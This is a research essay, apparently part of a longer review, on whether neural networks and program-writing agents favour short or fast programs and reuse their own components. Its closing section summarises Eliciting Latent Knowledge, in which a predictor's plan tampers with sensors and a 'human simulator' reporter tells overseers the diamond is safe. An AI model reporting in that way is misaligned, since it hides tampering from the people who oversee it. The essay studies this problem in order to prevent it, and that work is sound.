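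*From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) compared agents that operate desktop software using a library of skills with identical agents whose library stayed empty. The library helped more in some applications than in others. In the image editor GIMP, agents retrieved skills for tasks other than those that produced them. *SEAR* found that 12 skills carried over from one robot simulator to another appeared in 52 per cent of the programs that Opus wrote in the second simulator. Two of the five models carried over no skills. The skills that carried over were small and general, such as standard ways of grasping an object.

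### Supplied components against built ones

Components that people write seem to help more than those the systems build. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons of skills, which are documents and scripts that an agent loads when needed. Skills written by agents did not reproduce the gains from skills curated by people, and in data science, model-generated skills did no better than the task prompt alone.

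Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that language-model systems would also do better on mathematics with libraries written by people. In their earlier study, they suggest that TroVE had little to learn because Python's standard libraries already cover what the problems have in common. If so, TroVE's count is low partly because its programs relied on components they were given. The count left out import statements, because nobody can tell whether the model took one from the library or already knew it.

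Using a language model to measure program length may strengthen this preference. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) notes that minimising the number of tokens alone can produce unreadable programs, and instead measures description length by the probability that a language model gives to the code. A call that appears many times in similar programs in the model's training data then takes few bits. This could often favour trusted components, since many widely used ones are also well tested. But as with Solomonoff's code lengths, a popular routine with a known flaw could take fewer bits to call than a verified but obscure one.

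## Do neural networks favour short programs, fast programs or neither?

A neural network is a fixed arrangement of simple units plus a long list of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Unlike the systems described so far, it does not write a program whose bits and steps can be counted, and ordinary training never computes the length or running time of whatever the network has learned. Any preference for short or fast programs must therefore come from the functions that random weights tend to produce, from the way training moves the weights, or from a penalty that someone deliberately adds.

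### What random weights compute

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the map from each setting of a network's weights to the function the network then computes. Drawing the weights at random gives every function a probability, which is usually what researchers in this area mean by a network's prior.

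A single unit with two binary inputs shows how unevenly parameter settings can map to functions. The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Let each weight be −1 or 1, and let b be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, which makes 16 settings. With four of the settings, the unit always outputs 0, and with another four it always outputs 1. Eight other functions, including AND and OR, get one setting each. The remaining six of the 16 possible functions get none. They include XOR and the function that copies the first input, although hardly any program could be shorter than one that copies an input. The unit can't copy an input because neither weight can be zero.

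Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs, one binary output and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Seven bits have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. The counts fitted a curve on which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r × ln 2^128). On that curve, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1 per cent and the rarest about 3 × 10^−41, a range of 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can cover only about ten orders of magnitude.

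The common functions were simple ones. To measure this, the researchers wrote each function as its list of 128 answers and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which gives a low score to a string with many repeated stretches. They had expected the result from a theorem about maps in general, which limits the probability of an output f to

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is an estimate of the output's complexity, and a and b depend on the map. The theorem doesn't prove that a given map is biased. It says what form the bias takes if there is one. The reasoning resembles the earlier derivation of the simplicity prior from random input strings. A function that works whatever values most of the weights take will turn up more often than one that needs all of them set exactly.

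These measurements can't separate a preference for short programs from a preference for fast ones. A function's probability also correlated with the size of its smallest Boolean expression, which grows with the amount of computation as well as the length of the description. The Lempel-Ziv measure detects little besides repetition. It would give a high score to patternless output from a short program that runs for a long time, so a bias towards low scores isn't evidence of a bias towards such programs.

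### How strong the bias has to be

A bias might exist without affecting how well networks learn. Testing this requires varying the bias while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. The typical size of the random starting weights controls the bias in networks of such units. They used ten layers of 40 units, again on seven binary inputs, and raised the scale of the starting weights from 1 to 8.

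They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions that fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test half. Networks that started at scale 1 did well when the target function was simple, and usually learned a function a little simpler than the target. Networks that started at scale 8 did much worse on the same targets, and usually learned a more complex function. Both did badly when the target was very complex.

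Mingard and colleagues estimate that at scale 8 the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. That bias was too weak to make simple functions likely overall, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. Suppose each function has a probability proportional to 2^−αK. All the functions of complexity K together then have a probability proportional to 2^((1−α)K). If α is 1, every level of complexity has the same total probability. If α is 0.9, the functions at 120 bits are together 1,024 times as probable as those at 20 bits, and a randomly drawn function that fits the data will nearly always be complex. For the networks at scale 1, the total was almost the same at every level of complexity, which is roughly what a simplicity prior gives.

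Training could in principle override the prior's preferences, but in these experiments it mostly didn't. Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be by multiplying the prior by the chance that a function of each complexity fits the training set, and the prediction captured the main pattern at both scales. On small sets of real images (1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10), networks also generalised worse as the weight scale and the number of layers went up. The researchers limit their claim to why networks generalise at all. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from preferences that the training method adds, which their prior doesn't describe.

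The published *Peer Review File* shows that experts disagreed sharply about the evidence. One referee called the seven-input network "extremely unrealistic" and was never persuaded otherwise. The authors replied that physicists learned a great deal about magnets from an equally simple model, that their small network can express all 2^128 functions and can easily overfit, and that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave similar results. This reply is fair but incomplete, because the infinite-width calculations address the objection about size but not the gap between 128 possible inputs and the inputs of a language model.

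### A bias that depends on the parts

The tanh result implies that neural networks aren't inherently biased towards simplicity. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined the usual components one at a time. They gave networks random weights, plotted the resulting functions, and measured how quickly the output changes with the input and how well the output compresses.

| Pushes random networks towards simple functions | Makes no difference | Pushes them towards complex functions |
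|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar units | Width | Other units, such as tanh and sine |
| Small weights | Size of the constant terms | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer | | Depth |
| Residual connections, which let signals skip a layer | | Multiplying signals together, as attention does |

ReLU networks computed simple functions at any depth and weight scale. A network built to have no preference among frequencies was practically useless as a learner. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model, produced fairly repetitive text with its default activation functions and less repetitive text with tanh or sine.

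One of their tests bears directly on the choice between short and fast programs. The input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the task is to say whether their sum, modulo M, is at most M/2. A one-line program can do this for any M, and it is also fast when M is 4, because only the last two binary digits of each number matter. A standard ReLU network solved the task only for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, it fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. The smaller M is, the more often the answer flips as the sum rises, and ReLU networks tend to learn functions that change slowly. Some networks with other kinds of unit solved all three versions after the researchers tuned the strength of the signals entering each unit.

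One program for this task was both short and fast, but the network did not learn it. The network's simplicity bias favours smooth functions, which often, but not always, have short descriptions.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an outer training loop to design a network's units, choosing whatever shape generalised best on each dataset. For sorting images into classes, the loop produced units very close to those engineers already use. But when the networks had to predict a digit's value as a number on a scale from the same images, odd, irregular shapes did clearly better, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. On 16 spreadsheet-style datasets, where changing one entry can change the answer abruptly, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and networks with learned units closed the gap.

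A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to learn the wrong rule when two rules fit the data. In the 2024 experiments, Teney and colleagues placed a band of colour beside each handwritten digit, so that both the colour and the digit predicted the label. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour. Networks with a moderate bias identified the digit more accurately, but accuracy fell again when the bias was weaker still.

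### The forward pass as a time limit

Nothing so far involves a penalty on running time, and a standard network doesn't have one. In a single run, called a forward pass, it applies all its layers once, in order, whether the input is easy or hard. This fixed number of layers is a hard limit of the kind described for Turing machines in section 2. A 48-layer network can't compute a function that needs 100 layers in sequence, but it takes the same time to compute a function that needs five layers as one that needs all 48. Training may still favour shallow computations indirectly. For example, if longer chains of computation require larger weights, a training method that penalises large weights would incidentally penalise longer computations too.

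The depth limit does not discourage lookup tables, which are wide and shallow when built as circuits. It does exclude short programs that run for a long time, unless the network learns a faster way to compute the same result. A network that answers in one pass is therefore a poor approximation of Solomonoff's prior, however strongly it favours simplicity.

Designers can restore a graded penalty on running time in several ways. With early exit, the network has extra outputs at intermediate layers and can stop at any of them. If 90 per cent of inputs exit after layer 12 and the rest go through all 48, the average is 15.6 layers, and a penalty on layers used would reward that saving. Adaptive computation time, an older technique for networks that process their input in repeated steps, lets the network set the number of steps for each input and penalises it for taking many. Both techniques normally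 penalise average time, not worst-case time.

Language models can run more steps in sequence by writing out their reasoning. They produce each token, a word or piece of a word, in one forward pass, and the next pass can read it. A model with 48 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run up to 48,000 layers in sequence. The limit on running time then depends on how much the model writes, and a length penalty in training turns that limit into a penalty that grows with running time.

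Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses λ points for each token it writes, and can write either 500 tokens or 4,000. On a hard problem, the longer answer raises the chance of being right from 10 to 70 per cent, so it scores higher on average if λ is below 0.6/3,500, or about 0.00017. On an easy problem, it raises the chance only from 98 to 99 per cent, so λ would have to be below about 0.000003. If λ is between these two values, training favours long reasoning on the hard problem and short reasoning on the easy one, whereas a forward pass of fixed depth runs the same number of layers on both.

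A penalty on output length trades running time against errors and ignores description length. A model that has memorised the answer to a training problem can give it in a few tokens, and the penalty doesn't count the space the answer takes up in the weights. By the argument of section 3, the penalty on its own should therefore push models towards stored answers, which only new problems would expose. A designer also has to avoid rewarding quick wrong answers, for instance by penalising length only when the answer is correct. Tokens measure only part of the computation, since a model can sometimes do more of the work inside each forward pass and write less.

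### Charging for the weights

The most direct way to give a network a simplicity prior is to add the description length of its weights to the training loss. The total is then the two-part sum used in the MDL principle, with the weights as the hypothesis.

Weights are real numbers, so the number of bits needed to describe one depends on how precisely it has to be stated. Suppose the code is designed for weights that follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight that must be within about 0.01 of a particular value near 1 takes roughly 6.6 bits, and one that must be within about 0.1 takes roughly 3.3. A weight that could be anywhere on the curve takes none. A network with a billion weights can therefore have a shorter description than one with a million, if most of its weights don't matter.

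Such a measure could in theory come close to Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose some fixed set of weights made a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, behave as an interpreter for a universal machine. One could then turn any program into a network by adding the program's bits to those weights. If the code for the weights were efficient enough, the shortest network would exceed the shortest program by no more than a constant, as in the invariance theorem. No transformer of fixed size achieves this for all programs, because its time and memory would have to be free to grow. Even if the objective ranks the right network first, gradient descent, the usual training method, may never find it, because an interpreter needs precisely set weights, which random draws almost never produce.

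A cruder approach limits the number of nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. They tightened the limit until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each remaining weight connects two parts of the network, so the limit works much like a cap on circuit size, counted in wires instead of gates.

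To see how this affected the network's computations, the researchers made up 20 small tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the error at a set level. What remained was about 16 times smaller in the sparse model than in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code. The part that closed strings had 12 nodes and nine connections, and they could describe what each one did.

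Tightening the limit made these circuits smaller and the model worse at predicting code. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Gao and colleagues note that the larger network needs a somewhat longer description, which has to state which weights are nonzero. Writing the position of each nonzero weight as an address takes about 23 bits in a network of ten million weights and about 30 in a network of a billion. A cap on circuit size and a penalty on description length would therefore treat the larger network differently.

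Small circuits don't save time in practice either. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running their sparse models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with similar ability, partly because the hardware suits dense arithmetic. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

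One of the small circuits was also wrong. To decide whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two, the model averaged a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and checked whether the average was high enough. This works on short lists, but on long ones the average falls and the model closes a nested list with a single bracket. An unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment raises the average and makes the model close a flat list with two. The limit on connections hadn't selected a correct method, but it had made the circuit small enough to read, and the researchers predicted both failures from it before they tested for them.

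### Double descent and the size of the model

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger gives a general reason to doubt that selecting for speed works in neural networks. As engineers enlarge a model, its performance on new data often improves, then deteriorates, then improves again, a pattern called double descent. Performance is worst around the size at which the model can only just fit all its training data. Hubinger treats size as a stand-in for running time, since larger models need more computation. Choosing the fastest model that fits the data would then mean choosing one around the size that performs worst.

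Other evidence also indicates that the smallest network that fits the data is a poor choice. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the model that generalised best in its search had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the simplest one that could fit the data.

A commenter on Hubinger's essay objected that double descent experiments vary the width of the network, and that networks of equal depth run at about the same speed. Hubinger raises a similar objection to his own argument in the essay. If depth stands in for time, a heavy penalty on depth could be compatible with good performance, because engineers have found that models with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. He adds that this gives up half of the possible speed priors, because it abandons total size and average running time. The commenter's objection holds for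 elapsed time on parallel hardware but not for total work, since doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of multiplications.

Even for total work, double descent may be weaker evidence than Hubinger's argument needs. It concerns the size of the network that engineers choose before training, while a prior on circuits would penalise the connections that the trained network uses. The network can grow while the number of connections it uses falls. Teney and colleagues found in *Neural Redshift* that width has no effect on the complexity of random functions, and the sparse models improved when the network grew but the number of connections stayed fixed. A larger network may make it easier for training to find a small circuit.

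### Whether networks contain programs at all

The same commenter objected, more basically, that priors over programs are almost always a bad guide to how large, randomly initialised networks behave. The commenter thinks a circuit's influence depends mostly on how likely it is under the random starting weights. A circuit that is short or fast but unlikely at the start would have little influence, because training can more easily amplify the many useful fragments that are already there. The commenter appeals to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which training hardly changes the internal parts and only reweights them.

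The experiments on random weights mostly support the complaint. They showed a bias towards functions that many settings of the weights produce, but whether those functions were simple depended on the type of unit and the scale of the weights. The appeal to infinite width is weaker, because real networks develop new internal features during training. Mingard and colleagues expect this to be an important part of why they outperform other methods on large datasets. Some of what develops also looks much like a program. To track whether a Python variable holds a set or a string, one of OpenAI's sparse models copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and later uses the name to look up the type. One could count the parts of this two-step procedure and penalise each one.

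It is unclear how common such procedures are in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues chose their three worked examples for their apparent simplicity, and they say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. For those tasks, training might not come near the shortest program the network could have learned.

If the starting weights decide which circuits have a chance of forming, as the commenter believes, a designer can influence the outcome by changing those weights. The commenter suggests programming parts of a network by hand, setting the rest at random, and checking whether the network learns to use the programmed parts during training. A component installed this way would be the closest thing a network has to a primitive, although no rule would fix the penalty for calling it.

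## Do trained neural networks reuse their own components?

Unlike a program, a standard neural network can't call one copy of a routine whenever it needs it. Layer 10 can't use a circuit in layer 20, so a network that needs the same operation early in a computation and again later has to store it twice. However, a transformer layer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so a single copy of a circuit can handle several positions at once, as long as none of them needs another's result first.

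### What a second copy costs

Answering "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" takes two lookups, and the second can't begin until the first has identified Bob's mother. Researchers call this a two-hop question and the mother the bridge entity. Suppose there are 10,000 people, each with 17 relations (a mother, a boss and so on) to randomly chosen others. Naming one person takes about 13.3 bits. The table shows how much storage each method of answering needs.

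| Method | Stored answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One lookup, called twice | 170,000 | 2.3 million |
| The same lookup at two depths | 340,000 | 4.5 million |
| A separate answer to every two-hop question | 2,890,000 | 38 million |

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, investigated which method transformers use. They trained networks of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on facts about fictional people and estimated how much each network had learned. Earlier work had put the capacity of a well-trained transformer at about 2 bits of facts per parameter. The results fitted this limit far better on the assumption that the networks stored each fact twice than under either alternative. When the networks wrote out the bridge entity before answering, the results suggested that they stored each fact only once. Writing the name feeds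 it back in at the first layer, so the next forward pass can use the same lookup again.

This evidence is indirect, because it tests the storage method and the 2-bit limit together, and on one-hop questions the networks reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter. But tests on new questions support the same conclusion. Although every fact appeared in training as a one-hop question, the networks could not use a fact as the second step of a two-hop question unless it had also appeared in that position during training. A network that could call a single lookup twice would not have had this problem.

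The networks did not always learn even the two-copy solution. In a version with four relations per person and ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question, some small networks memorised each two-hop answer separately, although they could have done much better by combining facts. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the memorised answers had filled the networks' capacity, so that learning the single facts would at first have made performance worse.

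Needing a second copy also changes which components a simplicity prior favours. Suppose a task needs a component in two places. A trusted component takes 300 bits, while purpose-built replacements for the two places take 200 bits each, or 400 in total. A program can define the trusted component once and call it twice, at 12 bits a call, for a total of 324 bits, so the prior favours reuse. A network that needs the component at two depths has to store it twice, which takes 600 bits, so the prior favours the replacements. It could favour reuse again if the code for describing the weights could refer back to an earlier copy, but ordinary training uses no such code.

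### Circuits that serve more than one task

Different tasks can share a single copy of a component if each task needs it only once per forward pass. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports two tasks that share components in GPT2-Medium. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert are at school and that Robert gives a ring to someone, and it has to name Matthew as the recipient. In the other, it reads a list of three coloured objects and has to give the colour of one.

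To find the circuit for each task, the researchers studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on a different input, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right answer. Among the top 2 per cent of heads at each stage, 25 belonged to both circuits, four only to the name circuit and three only to the colour circuit. The number of shared heads divided by the number in either circuit, a measure called intersection over union, is 25 out of 32, or 78 per cent. This figure depends on the 2 per cent cut-off, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled rule for what belongs to a circuit.

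Other tasks overlapped much less. A circuit for choosing a later year had 18 components, of which four (22 per cent) were also in the colour circuit and three (17 per cent) were in the name circuit. Intersection over union would give lower figures, because it divides by the number of components in either circuit rather than the size of one. Overlap also varied with model size. In GPT2-Large, five of the ten most important heads were the same for the name and colour tasks, while in GPT2-XL none were. Several heads in GPT2-XL nevertheless did the same kind of copying on both tasks, so a larger model may have several heads able to do the same job and use different ones for different tasks.

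GPT2-Medium also used one of its components poorly in the colour task, where it answered only 49.6 per cent of the questions correctly. In the name task, three heads steer the copying heads away from the wrong name. These heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers adjusted these three heads and one other by hand, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent.

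A more recent model reuses arithmetic in less obvious settings. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by breaking its activity down into features, patterns that often have a recognisable meaning. One feature acts as an entry in an addition table, for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. It is active on sums such as 36 + 59, but also in tables of astronomical observations and in academic citations. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the model was using the feature to predict the year.

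They report no overlap statistic for addition. For translated texts they used intersection over union, which is the number of features active on both a paragraph and its translation, divided by the number active on either. The middle layers overlapped more than the first and last. However, overlap in activity can overstate reuse. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of 27 multilingual features were active in all three languages, but only 10 affected the answer enough to appear in all three circuit diagrams.

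These selected examples show that networks can reuse components, but not how often they do. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming either that reuse will occur in a new setting or that it will fail.

### The same operation learned twice

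Networks can also learn separate circuits for identical operations. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained small networks to do two additions modulo 100, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. They then froze the weights and trained a mask for each addition that removed every weight the addition did not need. They compared the masks using intersection over union and the number of shared weights divided by the number of weights in the smaller mask.

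The two additions shared few weights. In a feedforward network, removing all the weights needed for the first addition cut accuracy on it from 100 to 20 per cent, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94 per cent. The network could have used one adder for both, because it processed the two pairs of numbers in separate passes.

The same thing happened in an LSTM, a type of network that applies the same weights at every time step. In one version, it received the pairs one after the other, so it could have run one adder twice without storing a second copy. Yet after the researchers removed the weights for the first addition, accuracy on the second was still 96 per cent. Being able to reuse an adder without extra weights was therefore not enough to make the network do so.

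Csordás and colleagues suspect that routing makes reuse difficult. To use one adder for both pairs of numbers, a network must bring them to the same place in the same format, then send each sum to the right output. This routing is what section 4 calls an adapter, and it can be harder to learn than a second adder. Networks shared weights more readily when tasks had the same inputs and outputs, even if one task was addition and the other multiplication. The networks also had plenty of room for two adders, so training put little pressure on them to share one.

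### Facts that a model knows but can't combine

Large language models have a similar difficulty combining facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and two other models about fictional characters. One fact named a character's spouse, and another gave the spouse's birthplace. For 450 such pairs, training also included the two-hop question of where the character's spouse was born. For another 243 pairs, the models learned only the separate facts. They could recall these facts and usually combine them by writing out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

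The order in which the models stored the facts can't fully explain this. If that order were random and nothing else mattered, about half the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy would be around 50 per cent. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into higher ones, but accuracy stayed near chance. They suggest that a model learns one format for the spouse as an answer and another for the spouse as the subject of a question, so the output of the first lookup is unsuitable as input to the second.

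*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports a related explanation with an experiment on an 8-layer transformer. When the network answered a one-hop question, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into output. One-hop questions therefore did not train the upper layers to look up a fact from a bridge entity. The upper layers learned to do this only for facts that appeared as second steps during training, as Johnston and colleagues also found. Training the upper layers further on the remaining facts, presented in the internal format those layers would receive, in effect gave them the second copy and substantially improved performance.

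Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the role of format by changing facts about real entities. For example, a model might learn that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then have to name the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered 30 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 54 per cent on the same chains with their original facts. At the layer where the second lookup finishes reading the bridge entity (the country, in this example), the model's internal state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38 per cent of cases.

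Replacing that state with the model's usual representation of the new entity restored much of the lost ability, raising accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions from between 21 and 28 per cent, depending on the training method, to about 54 per cent. Adding a training term that makes the model store facts in this format brought accuracy on the full set to 71 per cent. So the second lookup still worked, and the new fact needed a suitable adapter. The result comes from a single-author preprint, but Shi found the same pattern in two other models. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that a simpler remedy for artificial data is to add training examples that map each bridge entity to itself.

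Models do better with facts they learned in their original training. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas internally before answering Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. Balesni and colleagues got about 20 per cent accuracy when the first fact was fictional and the second was real. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested newer models on real facts without letting them write out their reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop questions, while Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31 and 7 per cent.

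Those scores show that models can combine facts in a single pass, but not how many copies of each fact a model stores. A model trained on a fact in many contexts may have a copy at every depth where it is useful. Combining facts can also be difficult when the prompt supplies them. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave three people's birth years and matched each of three other people to one of them born in the same year. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, transformers with 8 billion parameters were right only about half the time, while guessing would be right a third of the time.

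### Looping over the same layers

A looped transformer runs the same group of layers several times in one forward pass. With ten layers and four rounds, it has as many sequential steps as a 40-layer network but only about a quarter of the weights. A component from the first round is available again in the second, so reusing it at different depths requires much less description length. The looped network still takes as long to run as the 40-layer one.

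To test their explanation, Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers of their network the same weights as the bottom four, so the second pass through those weights could use the lookups learned for the first. This looped network generalised on all their tests, including those where the second fact had appeared only on its own. It needed no further two-hop examples, which makes this the clearest evidence in this section that making reuse easier leads to more of it.

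Looping also saves parameters in larger models. In *Loopback Transformer*, Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared their looped design with standard transformers of 191 million to 3 billion parameters. The looped models predicted unseen text better with 40 to 75 per cent as many parameters, not counting those that convert words to and from internal vectors. Both kinds of model were trained on the same amount of text and ran the same number of layers. *Looped World Models* (2026) reports a two- to threefold gain in parameter efficiency for Ouro, a looped language model trained with the full modern process.

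*Tying the Loop* (2026) reports that, in experiments with Ouro, models had a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter with or without looping, so the gain from looping doesn't come from storing more facts per parameter. But the looped models were as good or better at combining facts, as one would expect if looping let a model use one copy of a fact at several depths.

Sharing weights also has drawbacks. *DeepLoop* (2026) explains that each shared weight receives a training signal from every round. If the signals agree, the weight's update can be multiplied by the number of rounds, and that update then affects every round. In *LoopDVR* (2026), a looped network for detecting objects in images used 3.2 million fewer parameters than the full-sized version but lost 1.2 points of average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy. The looped network has small adapters that let the shared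 layers behave differently in each round.

*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes other designs that don't require every round to use exactly the same weights, including some that select different groups of weights in each round. So a network that loops over the same layers may still perform different operations each time. Saving parameters this way shows that the layers can be used at several depths, but not that a particular component does the same job at each depth.

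### Frozen components

One test, suggested at the end of the previous section, is to install a component in a network and see whether training uses it. Csordás and colleagues came closest to this when they trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each using the same images with the pixels shuffled differently. After each task, they froze the weights it used and left the rest free for the next. They also trained a new first layer for each task, which could undo the shuffling, so all the later layers were suitable for reuse.

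The network mostly used free weights while it had them, and shared the frozen ones only when its capacity ran out. It reused many frozen weights in the later layers when the researchers biased it towards doing so. At the start of training, they gave each frozen weight a probability of about 0.88 of being part of the new task's circuit, compared with about 0.27 for a free one. A prior that used these probabilities as a code would need about 0.18 bits to include a frozen weight and about 1.9 bits to include a free one. In the experiment, the probabilities only set the starting point for training, and the researchers had to know in advance which weights were worth reusing.

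Shi's experiments give less direct evidence about adapters. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still used its existing component for the second lookup, but often gave it the wrong input, the old entity. LoRA's additional weights also change how the layers containing the lookup behave, so the experiments don't test a frozen component in isolation.

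None of these studies gives a network a frozen module or external tool that people have verified, and then tests whether training leads the network to use it properly, bypass it or repurpose it. Researchers could test this with the double-addition task by installing a verified adder, training the rest of the network around it, and then disabling the adder. If accuracy stayed high, the network had bypassed the adder. If accuracy fell, they would still have to check which numbers reached the adder and what the network did with the sums, since the network could depend on it for something other than addition. Repeating the test with different amounts of free capacity, and with and without a loop, would show how much the capacity needed for a second copy affects the result.

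## Would such a prior choose an answerer that reads a model's knowledge over one that imitates a person?

A model that forecasts the world accurately may hold information that its forecasts don't include. To extract that information, someone could train a second model to read the first one's internal state and answer questions about it. The second model could reuse the first one's work, as a program reuses a component, or it could use little of that work and give the answer a person would give.

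In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to ensure that training produces the reader rather than the imitator. They looked for a case in which each training method would fail, and rejected the method if they found a conceivable one. A rejection therefore doesn't mean that the method would usually fail.

### A diamond in a vault

Their example is a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. A predictor takes the first part of a camera's video and a sequence of actions the building could carry out, and forecasts the rest of the video. A search procedure tries many sequences and executes one whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show an old picture. The forecast would still look fine, but to forecast the video correctly,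 the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply training answers only for cases they understand, such as those where a weak AI operates the building and any tampering is obvious, but the reporter must also answer in cases they don't understand.

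To make the possible outcomes precise, they suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. Inference is working out the probabilities of the unobserved variables from the observed ones. The person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for each point in space, whose value is what is there.

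A direct translator computes the person's variables from the predictor's. It searches the points for the diamond and reports which of the person's descriptions fits. A human simulator runs the person's inference on only the actions and the predicted video. If a plan removes the diamond and fools the camera well enough, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

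The translator and the simulator give the same answers whenever a person can tell what happened, so correct training data can't separate them, but mistakes in the data favour the simulator. If the person mislabels 20 of 10,000 training questions, the simulator reproduces those mistakes, while the translator needs about 205 bits of corrections to match the data.

Better labels rule out some reporters that imitate a person, but not all of them. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. Someone operating the building exploits weakness 9 and labels the case as tampering. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks only weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 would miss the tampering, so it fails. A reporter that checks all hundred succeeds, but it still reasons only with a person's concepts and would miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. Christiano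 and colleagues conclude that training also needs some preference among the reporters that fit the data, which could come from a simplicity prior or a speed prior.

### Why the simulator may be shorter

A human simulator needs a model of how people reason, a procedure for inference, and a way to extract the video. None of these gets longer when the predictor grows. A translator needs a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, and these definitions may get longer as the predictor's representation of the world diverges from the person's.

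Suppose the simulator takes 50,000 bits and the questions involve 20 concepts. If each concept takes 500 bits to define, the translator takes 10,000 bits and a simplicity prior selects it. If each definition takes 5,000 bits, the translator takes 100,000 and the prior selects the simulator. Training a separate reporter for each question favors the translator, which then needs only one 5,000-bit definition, while the simulator still needs most of its model of a human. But a single definition could exceed 50,000 bits. For example, the number of people in a room is harder to define in terms of molecules than solid objects, and harder still in terms of atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example can't be extended forever, because the physical world has finite complexity.

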